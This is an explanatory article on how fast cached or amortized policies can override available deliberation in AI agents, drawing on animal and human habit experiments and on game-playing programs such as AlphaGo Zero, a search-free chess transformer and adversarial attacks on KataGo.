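# When fast learned policies displace deliberation in AI agents

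## What is a cached policy, and when has it taken over?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions toward a goal, such as steering a robot arm, playing a move in a game, editing a file or sending an email. At each step, it can either work out what to do on the spot or use a response already prepared by training or storage. Working out an action takes time and computation, while a prepared response takes almost none and, in familiar situations, is usually what the agent would have worked out anyway. Developers therefore have a standing reason to shift work from deliberation to prepared responses, and much of AI engineering consists of doing so. This becomes a problem when a prepared response no longer fits the situation but still determines the action, even though the agent could have worked out a different one.

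In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action. "Brake when the light is red" is a simple example. A chess program's policy covers every position that could arise, and is stored in the weights of a neural network, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than written out by hand. One policy may look up its action in a table, while another may run a long search each time. Deliberation means computing an action at the time of choice, by searching, planning or reasoning in steps about its consequences. A cached policy returns an action directly, using work from earlier training or past tasks.

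The term comes from computing, where a cache stores a result so that the machine doesn't have to compute it again. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, a paper by Daw, Niv and Dayan on how brains choose actions, uses the word more narrowly. There, caching means storing a single number for an action or situation that summarizes the long-run reward to expect from it. The paper contrasts this with tree search, which chains together short-term predictions (press the lever and a pellet drops, go to the tray and eat it) and values the action by the outcome they lead to. The stored number is quick to look up, but it doesn't change when the reward loses its value, because it contains no information about what the reward was.

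A closely related idea is amortized inference. Inference means working out what is probably true from evidence, and amortizing it means training a model to output solutions directly, so that the computation is done once and serves later uses. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrate this with a photograph that most people cannot make sense of at first. Once people have found the dalmatian in it, they see the dog instantly at every later viewing because they reuse the old solution. Gershman and Goodman also tested whether people reuse an answer inside a larger problem. The 146 participants saw a chain of command in which an enemy was bribing officers, and judged who would defect. One hard question contained an easier one as a part. Among participants who answered the easier question first, answers to it helped predict answers to the hard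 one, though the correlation was modest (0.28). Among those who answered it afterwards, there was no such link. A second experiment confirmed that reuse saves time. Reuse also carries any error in the stored answer into later answers that depend on it.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Many current agents run on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, numbers representing the tokens so far go through a fixed series of layers, which produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it, and runs the next pass on the longer text. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for practitioners, writes the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x as p(y | x) =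 ∏ p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. An answer of T tokens takes T passes, and each pass has the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Asked how many hours lie between 9:40 on Tuesday and 14:10 on Thursday, a model can give a number immediately, or it can first write that two full days make 48 hours and that 9:40 to 14:10 adds 4.5, and then answer 52.5. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the model can store intermediate results in the text and do more computation before answering. Many models offer both a thinking mode, with a chain of thought, and a direct mode, without one. The chain of thought is the closest a language model comes to visible deliberation, but nothing in the procedure guarantees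 that the answer depends on it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers produce as it runs. To build one, they might run the model on a few thousand questions, record the activations at a chosen layer, and label each record with the fact of interest, such as which option the model went on to choose. Then they fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations. If the formula also works on new questions, the information was present at that layer when the activations were recorded, possibly before the model had written any reasoning. To find out whether the model also uses the information, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

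### Direct and amortized optimization

The difference between working out and recalling has an exact form. Let x be a situation, y a possible action, and f(y; x) the cost of taking y in x. Direct optimization solves the problem afresh for each situation:

y*(x) = the y that minimizes f(y; x)

Amortized optimization, as Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, sets it out, learns a function that goes straight from situations to solutions. Call it ŷ_θ(x), where θ stands for the weights of a network. Training looks for

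the θ that minimizes the average of f(ŷ_θ(x); x) over situations x drawn from p(x)

where p(x) describes how often each situation turns up. If solved examples already exist, training can instead push the network's outputs toward those solutions. Amos gives a measure of the saving from a network that learns compact descriptions of handwritten digits. Solving a batch of 1,024 of its optimization problems from scratch took 8 seconds. The amortized version reached solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds.

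Because the formula minimizes an average over p(x), rare situations add little to the total, and the function can be badly wrong in them. What Amos calls a fully amortized model also doesn't use f after training, so its outputs stay the same even if f changes. A semi-amortized model can still use f, typically to improve a first guess in several steps, which sacrifices some speed for some flexibility.

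Direct optimization improves with more computation at the moment of choice. A chess program that searches needs the rules and enough time, and with unlimited computation it finds the best move. A purely amortized player needs a great many example games, and unlimited computation gives it the best summary of those games, which may not include the best move. The difference shrinks if the developer spends the extra computation on better data. The training method also doesn't determine how a network chooses its moves. A network trained by amortization may have learned to run some kind of search within its layers, though a fixed number of layers leaves little room for a long one. So it is not obvious that cached policies are safer than planners, and people who study the question disagree.

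Most real systems mix direct and amortized optimization. Exhaustive search is impractical in any large problem because the possible sequences of actions multiply with every step, so game-playing programs use a learned policy to pick a few promising moves and search mainly among those. Developers of language models can also use either method or both. With a program that scores replies, they can have the model write a hundred and keep the best, which is direct optimization, or train the model until its first reply scores well, which is amortized. A chain of thought is also a mixture, because it may amount to deliberation spread over many passes, but each pass is a trained response to the text so far.

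### System 1, System 2 and the trouble with "fast"

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberative thinking. Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend the distinction, call it ancient in origin. Theories built on it are called dual-process theories, and the two kinds of thinking are popularly labeled System 1 and System 2. AI researchers have borrowed these labels, which don't always fit. Roitman classes language models as System 2 because they generate one token after another, and reserves System 1 for models that return a decision in one pass or a few. The handbook offers this only as an analogy about computational profile. Even so, a language model can make hundreds of passes without deliberating, as when it recites a memorized poem.

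The main criticism of the System 1 and System 2 labels is that each groups properties that don't have to occur together. System 1 is supposed to be fast, effortless and unconscious, and System 2 slow, effortful and conscious. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, Keren and Schul question whether such theories are coherent and whether the evidence supports two systems. In Roitman's summary of their case, experiments show that speed, effort and awareness can vary separately, so a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. Response time alone therefore cannot show whether someone reasoned.

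The speed of an answer also doesn't show whether it is correct. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews experiments on puzzles like this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so what does the ball cost? The answer that springs to mind is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. In "two-response" studies, participants answer at once, under time pressure or while memorizing something else, and then answer again with all the time they want. Most of those who end up right were right the first time, which is evidence against the view that sound reasoning means correcting a bad hunch. De Neys also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which constraints on deliberation lowered accuracy across a range of classic bias tasks from 62% to 52%, a real loss that still left most of the correct answers intact.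 De Neys concedes that researchers can't rule out some deliberation in the first answer, because the theory doesn't specify how many seconds intuition lasts. The definitions of deliberation and cached policy avoid that problem because they depend on when the work happened, not on how long the answer takes.

### Ten against six

An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A has always given a reward of 10 and action B gives 6, so the agent rightly favours A. Then A's reward drops to 0.

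A planner has a model of which outcome each action leads to and how much that outcome is worth. If it learns that A's outcome is now worth 0 instead of 10, it compares 0 with B's 6 and immediately switches to B. An agent with cached values stores only the two numbers, 10 for A and 6 for B. Suppose it always takes the action with the higher number and, after each trial, moves that number 10% of the way toward the payoff it received. Each payoff of 0 leaves 90% of the old value, so after n more trials of A, A's value is 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

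| Trials of A since the change | Cached value of A | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | A |
| 1 | 9.0 | A |
| 2 | 8.1 | A |
| 3 | 7.3 | A |
| 4 | 6.6 | A |
| 5 | 5.9 | B |

The agent needs five more trials of A before it switches, and it forgoes 30 in payoffs during them. It would need one trial if it updated by 50% per trial, and 51 if it updated by 1%. A slow update is useful when payoffs are noisy, because it stops one unlucky result from overturning a good choice. The planner switches quickly only because the news updated its model of what A brings. With an outdated model, it would keep choosing A too.

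News alone does not change the cached value of A, which changes only through trials of A. Experimenters who study habits in animals test for this by making a food worthless and watching whether the trained action continues. A language model whose weights stay fixed during use has, in effect, a learning rate of zero, so even repeated failure does not change the tendencies that training left in its weights. A notice in the prompt can change the answer, but only as far as training has made the model responsive to such notices.

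### The three conditions

An agent can have both the stored values and a planner with the new information. If the stored values determine its action, the agent takes A five more times, even though its planner would have chosen B. This is a takeover, in which a cached policy determines the action when available deliberation would have chosen differently.

1. Deliberation is available: the agent has the facts, the ability and the time to work the choice out.
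2. Deliberation would choose a different action from the cached policy.
3. The cached response wins, meaning that it determines what the agent does.

An agent with only stored values makes the same five bad choices, but its cached policy hasn't taken over, because the agent can't deliberate. Nor has a cached policy taken over if it favors another action but the agent works out B and then does B. A model may reach one answer after two seconds of reasoning and another after an hour, so a claim of takeover should state how much deliberation it assumes. The definition doesn't require deliberation to be right, since a planner with a faulty model can lead an agent to abandon a sound habit. Takeovers matter most when deliberation would have corrected a mistake, which an investigator has to establish separately.

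A cached policy has not taken over when it gives a fast correct answer, because deliberation that gets the problem right would have returned the same answer. The participant who immediately says "five cents" has only saved time. A model may also write a chain of thought that has no effect on its answer, and such text may be a poor guide to where the answer came from. Roitman recounts an early human parallel from Wason and Evans, whose subjects often justified their choices in a logic task with reasons that had not produced them. Even in these cases, a cached policy has taken over only if proper deliberation would have led to a different answer.

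Takeovers are easy to miss because an action looks the same whether it came from deliberation or a cached policy. Developers often train a cached policy on the results of deliberation, so the two agree in nearly every situation, and a test made of ordinary cases mostly covers situations where they agree. If they disagree in one situation out of 200, a random test of 100 cases has a 61% chance of including no such situation, and an agent that gets every one of them wrong loses only half a percentage point of overall accuracy. Distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use, can make these cases far more common without any change in the agent.

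De Neys raises a difficulty about human reasoners that also applies to an agent monitoring itself. To notice that an intuition conflicts with what deliberation would conclude, one must already have deliberated. An agent that deliberates in full to check its cached policy loses the time the policy was meant to save, but if it doesn't deliberate at all, it has nothing to compare the policy's answer with. Feedback can get around this when it arrives. For example, a payoff of 0 where the agent expected 10 is a clear signal to stop and think. An agent that files a report every Friday and never learns whether anyone could use it will get no such signal.

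## What do animal and human habits show about such a takeover?

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects and wants the food, or out of habit. As long as the food is good, an observer can't tell which. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, trace this debate to the first half of the twentieth century. Stimulus-response theorists held that reward strengthens a direct link between a situation and a movement, with no expectation of the result involved. Edward Tolman held that rats learn a map of their maze and use it to find their way. In support of his view, rats that had explored a maze without reward later learned the way to food faster than newcomers. Rats also pause at junctions and look from side to side, and they do this less as they learn the maze. Some researchers took this as a sign that search was giving way to something more automatic,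 but they had no clean way to test it.

### The devaluation experiment

In the early 1980s, Adams and Dickinson developed a test of whether an action is goal-directed, meaning that the animal performs it for the sake of its result. To qualify, the animal must know what result the action brings and want that result at the moment of choice. The test, now known as outcome devaluation, has three steps.

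1. **Training.** Experimenters put a hungry rat in a box where pressing a lever delivers food pellets.
2. **Devaluation.** Away from the lever, usually in the home cage, they make the pellets worthless to the rat. They either let it eat its fill of them or pair them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
3. **Test.** They return the rat to the box and count its presses while the lever delivers nothing. Other rats, whose pellets have kept their value, take the same test for comparison.

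The test works because no pellets drop in the third step. If they did, the rat's stored value for the lever would fall trial by trial, as in the ten-against-six example, and the rat would soon behave like one that had thought ahead. With the dispenser off, the rat cannot learn from pressing that the lever now leads to something bad. All the rats press less as they find that nothing comes, but a rat can press less than the comparison rats only by combining two facts it learned in different places, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

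After moderate training, rats do press less for the devalued food. After extensive training, they keep pressing.

This second result has limits even in rats. Dolan and Dayan note that habits appear most readily when there is one action and one reward, on an interval schedule, where the next reward becomes available only after some time has passed and extra presses gain little. Daw and colleagues cite experiments in which rats used two actions to earn two different rewards and stayed sensitive to devaluation despite long training. Going to the food tray, the last step before eating, also seems to stay sensitive when lever pressing does not, though Daw and colleagues find this evidence less persuasive. More recent rodent studies have had trouble reproducing the basic effect.

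Persistence alone also doesn't establish a takeover, because an overtrained rat might no longer know what the lever brings. Evidence from brain damage makes that less likely. The outer part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, supports habits, and the inner part supports goal-directed action. Rats with damage to the outer part stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train, while rats with damage to the inner part form habits early. Daw and colleagues conclude that each system can stand in for the other when it would not normally be in charge. But a lesion made before training shows only what a rat learns without its habit circuit. In more relevant experiments, researchers changed the expression of habits by temporarily shutting down a region of the frontal cortex, which suggests that something other than lost knowledge keeps the overtrained rat at the lever.

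### Why practice favours the cache

Daw and colleagues explain the shift by treating the planner and the cache as two ways of estimating the probability that an action will eventually lead to reward. Each estimate has an uncertainty, a measure of how far it is likely to be from the truth. For each action, the agent uses the less uncertain estimate, even if it is lower, and then chooses actions in proportion to their estimated values.

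The two estimates have different sources of error. The planner can learn a lot from little experience, because one discovery about what follows what immediately changes its estimate for every earlier action. But it has to chain predictions together and approximate when there are many branches, so Daw and colleagues add some error for each step of search, and practice does not remove this error. The cache learns the value of one situation partly from the stored value of the next, so new information is slow to reach the values of earlier situations, and the cache's early estimates are poor. But looking up a stored value adds almost no error.

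A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this plays out. Let n be the number of trials of an action that are recent enough to count, and let d be the number of steps the planner must search to reach the food:

planner's uncertainty = 100/n + 2d

cache's uncertainty = 300/n

The cache has the smaller uncertainty once n, the number of trials that count, is above 100/d, where d is the number of steps to the food. A lever press is two steps away, so the cache needs more than 50 trials. Entering the food tray is one step away, so it needs more than 100. Because the task might change, old trials gradually stop counting and n levels off. Suppose it levels off at 80, or at 40 per action for a rat that divides its time between two actions.

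| Action and training | n | Planner's uncertainty | Cache's uncertainty | Which one sets the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press, early | 10 | 14 | 30 | Planner |
| Lever press, long training | 80 | 5.25 | 3.75 | Cache |
| Tray entry, long training | 80 | 3.25 | 3.75 | Planner |
| Lever press, long training with two actions | 40 | 6.5 | 7.5 | Planner |

Daw and colleagues ran full simulations that used the rules of probability to track each method's uncertainty, and got the same pattern. The rats also show this pattern in each of these cases.

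The rule is sensible because it picks the estimate that should be more accurate, but it can still produce a takeover. When the rat gets sick in its home cage, the planner's estimate for the lever drops at once, while the cached value stays high and its uncertainty stays low. The agent then acts on the outdated cached value because its uncertainty is lower.

*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) points out a difficulty with models that run the habitual and goal-directed controllers side by side. If the planner is always working, it is hard to see why habitual actions should be any faster. Comparing the controllers' uncertainties raises a similar problem, since the agent needs to know how uncertain the planner's answer is before it can decide to skip planning. Alternatively, the agent could recognize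 a familiar context, such as the bathroom first thing in the morning, and apply the balance between habit and planning that it has learned for that context.

### One objective, two kinds of control

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, derive a habit-like controller and a goal-sensitive one from a single training objective, without comparing uncertainties. They start from the minimum description length principle, which says that the best model M of some data D is the one with the smallest value of

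L(M) + L(D | M)

Here L(M) is the number of bits it takes to write down the model, and L(D | M) is the number it takes to write down the data once the model is known. A good model is therefore short and leaves few exceptions to list. Moskovitz and colleagues treat the agent's own behaviour as the data. The agent acts from a policy π, and a simpler policy π₀ serves as the summary of π. Training looks for the pair that maximizes

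E[R] − λ [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

where E[R] is the expected reward, L(π₀) is the complexity of the summary, L(π | π₀) measures how far π departs from it, and λ sets how much simplicity counts against reward.

Both policies were neural networks of the same size with the same inputs, but π₀ had noisy connections and a training penalty that favoured more noise, which limited how much information it could hold. In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places the agent should go to, and it indicated one place more often than the other. π₀ learned to ignore the cue. The complete agent followed the cue, but when the researchers disabled π, it always went to the more frequent place.

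They found a similar split in the Stroop task, in which a colour word such as "red" appears in coloured ink and the task is to either read the word or name the ink colour. The π₀ network responded to the word regardless of the instruction. The complete agent departed from π₀ most, and responded most slowly, when it had to name the ink colour and the word named a different one. Agents trained with the complexity penalty also learned new goals in a familiar setting faster than agents trained on reward alone.

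Daw and colleagues treat a habit as a stored value that does not record which outcome it stands for, while Moskovitz and colleagues treat it as a policy that leaves out the current goal because it then takes fewer bits to describe. Neither of the networks in Moskovitz and colleagues' model has a procedure for searching through consequences, so π may also be a cached policy, but one that uses the current goal.

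The objective also affects when the habit prevails, because it penalizes each departure from π₀ by λ times the bits the departure takes. A departure is worthwhile only if it brings enough extra reward to outweigh that penalty. The penalty is large for rare goals because π₀ gives a low probability to the actions they need. If λ is high and the reward is small, the whole agent does better on this objective by following the habit, even though it loses reward.

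### Training people into habits

If practice works on people as it does on rats, people who have repeated an action many times should keep doing it after its outcome loses value. For years the main evidence for this was a single 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, with 31 participants. Participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, one group for a day and the other for three days, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. After that, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

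de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to induce habits by overtraining, made between 2011 and 2016. None worked. In the first, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a left or right foot pedal to cancel an electric shock to the wrist on that side. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist, told the students that it would receive no more shocks, and ran nine test trials without any shocks at all. More practice did not make the students more likely to press the pedal for the disconnected wrist.

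Another version used a loud noise instead of a shock, a third experiment used a task in which some outcomes become worthless, and the last two repeated the snack experiment of Tricomi and colleagues. Each group had at least 24 people, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original. The failure with the shocks could be due to too little practice, since there were only 33 trials, but that can't explain the results of the two snack experiments or the later ones by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, who also found no effect of the extra days of practice.

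Hardwick and colleagues (2019) gave people far more practice and then limited their time to think. Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2023) describe the design in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four stimuli. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other practised only until it knew the pairings, about 40 trials. Both groups then learned a revised set of pairings in which two of the stimuli had swapped keys.

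In the test, participants had to press a key in time with the last of four tones. The stimulus appeared at an unpredictable moment before that tone, so the experimenters controlled how long each person had to prepare. When time was short, the heavily practised group gave the old response more often than the other group. With more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that the old responses came back when participants had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare.

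Hardwick and colleagues infer that habits can be latent, meaning that the old response persists in people who are choosing correctly and appears only when the correct response is not ready in time. This is the closest human evidence to a takeover, because the participants had learned the new pairings and could use them with a little more time. Whether it counts as a takeover depends on how much deliberation the claim assumes. A person who needs 600 milliseconds to deliberate but has only 400 cannot do so on that trial, even if they can when given more time. The task also requires people to remember a new rule, which is simpler than planning through consequences.

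Other experiments with deadlines had similar results. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), overtrained participants favoured their more practised behaviour when they responded within about half a second to a second. The effect had largely disappeared at two and a half to three seconds, so a general weakness of control is unlikely to explain it. Frölich and colleagues had 100 people press keys at a fast pace without telling them that the targets often followed a repeating sequence of twelve. Occasionally two targets appeared, and participants were supposed to pick the one more likely to earn a reward. Their choices were biased toward the key that came next in the sequence, most strongly among those who had learned the sequence best.

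People can still control a habit under a deadline, however. Wagner and colleagues gave 60 participants a revised version of this task with a limit of 600 milliseconds, and found that they suppressed the sequence when it led to the worse target and used it when it led to the better one.

### What the tests measure

Part of the trouble with human habits may lie in the tests. Besides devaluation, researchers can use contingency degradation, which changes what an action does and leaves the value of the reward alone. The strength of the link between pressing and reward is

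ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press)

In the experiments by Molinero and colleagues, participants trained over three days, with 24 two-minute blocks for one symbol and six for another. During training, pressing brought a reward with probability 0.6 and not pressing brought none, so ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, was 0.6. In the test, pressing still brought a reward with probability 0.6, but not pressing brought one with probability 0.9. ΔP fell to −0.3, so the best strategy was to stop pressing.

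In the first experiment, with 50 people, the response rate fell from about 0.9 per second to 0.36 for the less practised symbol and 0.38 for the overtrained one. The data were about seven times more likely if overtraining had no effect than if it had an effect. A second experiment, with 57 people, also found no evidence of an effect. An unplanned comparison in the first experiment had hinted at one, so Molinero and colleagues made it the main comparison in a third experiment, with 147 people, which showed no sign of it. They registered their plans before each experiment, so they could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

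Some participants kept pressing, but they tended to be the ones who still believed that pressing helped. They were pursuing a result and were wrong about how to get it, although their key presses alone would have looked like a habit.

The same confusion can arise over what people want. Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues found that most participants in both the short- and long-training groups kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it. Both teams suggested that a single day was enough to form a habit, which left no room for more training to show an effect. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many of those participants may still have wanted the snack because they could save it for later.

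To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money, then announced that one of the two would now cost participants money. Among the 107 participants, longer training again made no difference to how much they adjusted. About 66% fell into a group that clearly responded to the change, and this group was larger after long training (40 of 52) than after short training (31 of 55), the opposite of what a habit account predicts. People whose ratings of the two treasures differed less after the announcement also changed their pressing less. This correlation was modest (0.32), and it was weaker in the data of Pool and colleagues (0.20) and Gera and colleagues (0.28), so failed devaluation probably explains only some of the persistence. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had also predicted a single goal-directed group but found two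 groups, although even the less responsive one mostly adjusted in the right direction.

In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) examined whether time pressure exposes habits regardless of the test used. They compared two tests, each given after the same six days and 1,440 trials of training. Participants played a character called Sam, who contacted four organizations by phone or bicycle and so got to meet people or enjoy nature. Then 29 participants learned that Sam was bored with one of these outcomes and should stop responding to the organizations that led to it. Another 28 learned that two organizations had swapped their preferred means of contact. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

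| | Swapped responses | Devalued outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response to the change | Choose the other action | Do nothing |
| Old responses as preparation time increased | Fell by 19 to 28 percentage points | Did not fall, and rose slightly |
| Habit index at 0.2–0.5 seconds | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Drop in the index with more time | 0.32 to 0.41 | 0.03 to 0.06 |

The habit index compares responses after a change with responses where nothing had changed, to account for how readily people respond in general. The index rose slightly in the devaluation group, but much of that rise came from two participants who seem to have done the opposite of what they were told. Even the corrected index fell far less in that group than in the group with swapped responses.

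One likely reason is that doing nothing is the correct response on devalued trials, so someone who has not had time to react gets the same score as someone who has thought it through. With very little time, people in the devaluation group often did nothing, even on about a fifth of the trials where they should have responded. Molinero and colleagues raise a similar point about their own test, which also required people to hold back. Participants in the devaluation group also got worse at matching organizations to outcomes, from 93% correct at the start to 79% after training, and those who knew the matches less well tended to show more apparent habit. Rafei and colleagues tested different people in the two groups and had no group with little training, so they cannot fully separate habits from random errors made in a hurry.

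Researchers have often treated these tests as interchangeable, though *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) notes that there is almost no evidence that they are. The best-supported finding in humans is that a well-practised response can resurface when people have too little time to prepare a newer one. There is much weaker evidence that repetition alone makes people indifferent to outcomes.

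### From habits to AI agents

The idea of a latent habit may well carry over to AI. An agent that gives the right answer when it can reason at length may still have the old response in its weights, and a test that always allows long reasoning will miss it. If the developer later shortens the reasoning to save money, the old response could reappear, as it did when Hardwick's participants had to answer under a deadline. The human experiments are a reason to check for this, but they can't show that it happens in a neural network.

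The disputes over measuring habits apply more directly to AI agents, because they concern the logic of the test. Suppose an email agent keeps sending a weekly report after its instructions say that nobody needs it. The agent might be following a cached policy. It might also have failed to connect the instruction with this report, or be pursuing another purpose that the report still serves. An investigator has to rule out the last two explanations before calling the behaviour a habit. It also helps to choose a case in which the correct response is to take a different action rather than just stop, since an agent that stops for an unrelated reason would otherwise pass.

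Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Neuroscientists can damage one circuit in a rat and leave another working, but a language model's thinking mode and direct mode run on the same weights. Wagner and colleagues point out that even in brains, the two systems may be less separate than they once seemed. The comparison is closer for agents that keep a store of past plans alongside a separate planner, because a developer can switch off one and leave the other running. Tiredness and stress, which may weaken people's control over their habits, have no obvious counterpart in a model's weights.

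Another difference is that animals and people can learn during a test. Each rewarded lever press can strengthen a rat's habit, so experimenters withhold food during the test, partly to keep the test from changing the rat. Molinero and colleagues likewise worried that one test block would put their participants on guard for the next. A language model with fixed weights can start every trial from the same state, so an investigator can give it the same case a thousand times, with and without reasoning, and none of those trials will affect the others.

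## How do game-playing programs turn search into fast judgement?

The strongest programs for chess and Go use a neural network to suggest promising moves and a search to examine them. Developers also train the network on the search's results, so after each round of training the network can pick some good moves that it previously needed the search to find.

### Expert iteration

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called this loop expert iteration. The network is the apprentice and the search is the expert. They tested it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite edges. Each round has four steps.

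1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records how strongly it favours each move.
3. The developers train a new apprentice to predict the expert's preferences from the position alone.
4. The new apprentice steers the expert's next searches toward promising moves, which makes the expert stronger.

The expert was a Monte Carlo tree search, which runs thousands of simulated games from the current position. Each simulation mostly follows moves that have done well so far, but sometimes tries moves the search has rarely explored. The program then plays the move it has tried most often.

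The apprentice can learn from the expert's chosen move alone, or from the share of search visits that each move received. Networks trained these two ways predicted the expert's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7% respectively. But the network trained on visit shares played better, by about 50 Elo points (a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four). When two moves are almost equally good, the search divides its visits between them, so training on visit shares penalizes the network less for confusing them and more for errors that lose games.

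After more training, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. The network therefore played about as well with a single evaluation per move as the search did with all its simulations. When Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. The network made the search take twice as long, but doubling the plain search's simulations would have won it only 56% of games. Training the network to imitate the search and then using it to improve the search resembles the alternation in iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for supervising advanced AI.

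### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned through the same kind of loop, starting from random play. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, its network has two outputs: a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. At each step of a simulation, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

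Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the position, Q is the average estimate of the positions reached through that move, P is the probability the network first gave the move, and N is the number of visits so far. The network affects the search through both the moves it suggests and its estimates of the positions they lead to.

Once a game is over, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

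(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual winner and π(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalizes differences from the search, and the third discourages large weights. For example, suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. With the simplest setting, the target for that move is 1,200/1,600, or 75%, and training pushes the network's first impression toward it. The next search then starts from that better impression. AlphaZero later applied this loop to chess and shogi as well.

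The final version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. With five seconds per move, it had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search, but more than 2,000 points below the full program. The Hex network had caught up with a plain search, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network was being compared with a search that used the network itself, so every improvement in the network also strengthened the search.

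### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a search a network can learn by copying its results. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimates. The program plays the legal move that the network rates highest.

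The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers. Ruoss and colleagues then ran a tournament between programs with and without search.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
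|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method | 2,292 | 2,858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| The largest transformer, compared with Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move | 2,299 | 2,711 | 95.4% | 99.8% |

The transformer's rating is 412 points below Stockfish's, so Stockfish would be expected to score about 90% in games between them. On Lichess, the transformer's rating against other programs was only 2,299, far below its rating against humans. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this difference may arise because humans resign lost positions while programs play on, because ratings from the two groups may not be comparable, and because programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

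One weakness came from the training data, in which Stockfish gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty. With several winning moves rated equally, the transformer could switch from one winning plan to another without finishing the game, and sometimes it drew or lost. Like the cached value of a lever press, the estimate recorded how good the result was but not how to reach it. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked winning, so the program used some search in those positions.

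### What search could not repair in Go

Search improves on the network's initial judgement, so it might also catch the network's mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which also learns to imitate its own search. They trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary could query KataGo's network while planning its moves.

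In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs.

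More search reduced KataGo's losses, but only gradually. Without search, it lost all 1,000 games. With 4,096 visits per move, at which it is already much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97.3% of another 1,000. It lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move and 72% of 50 with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

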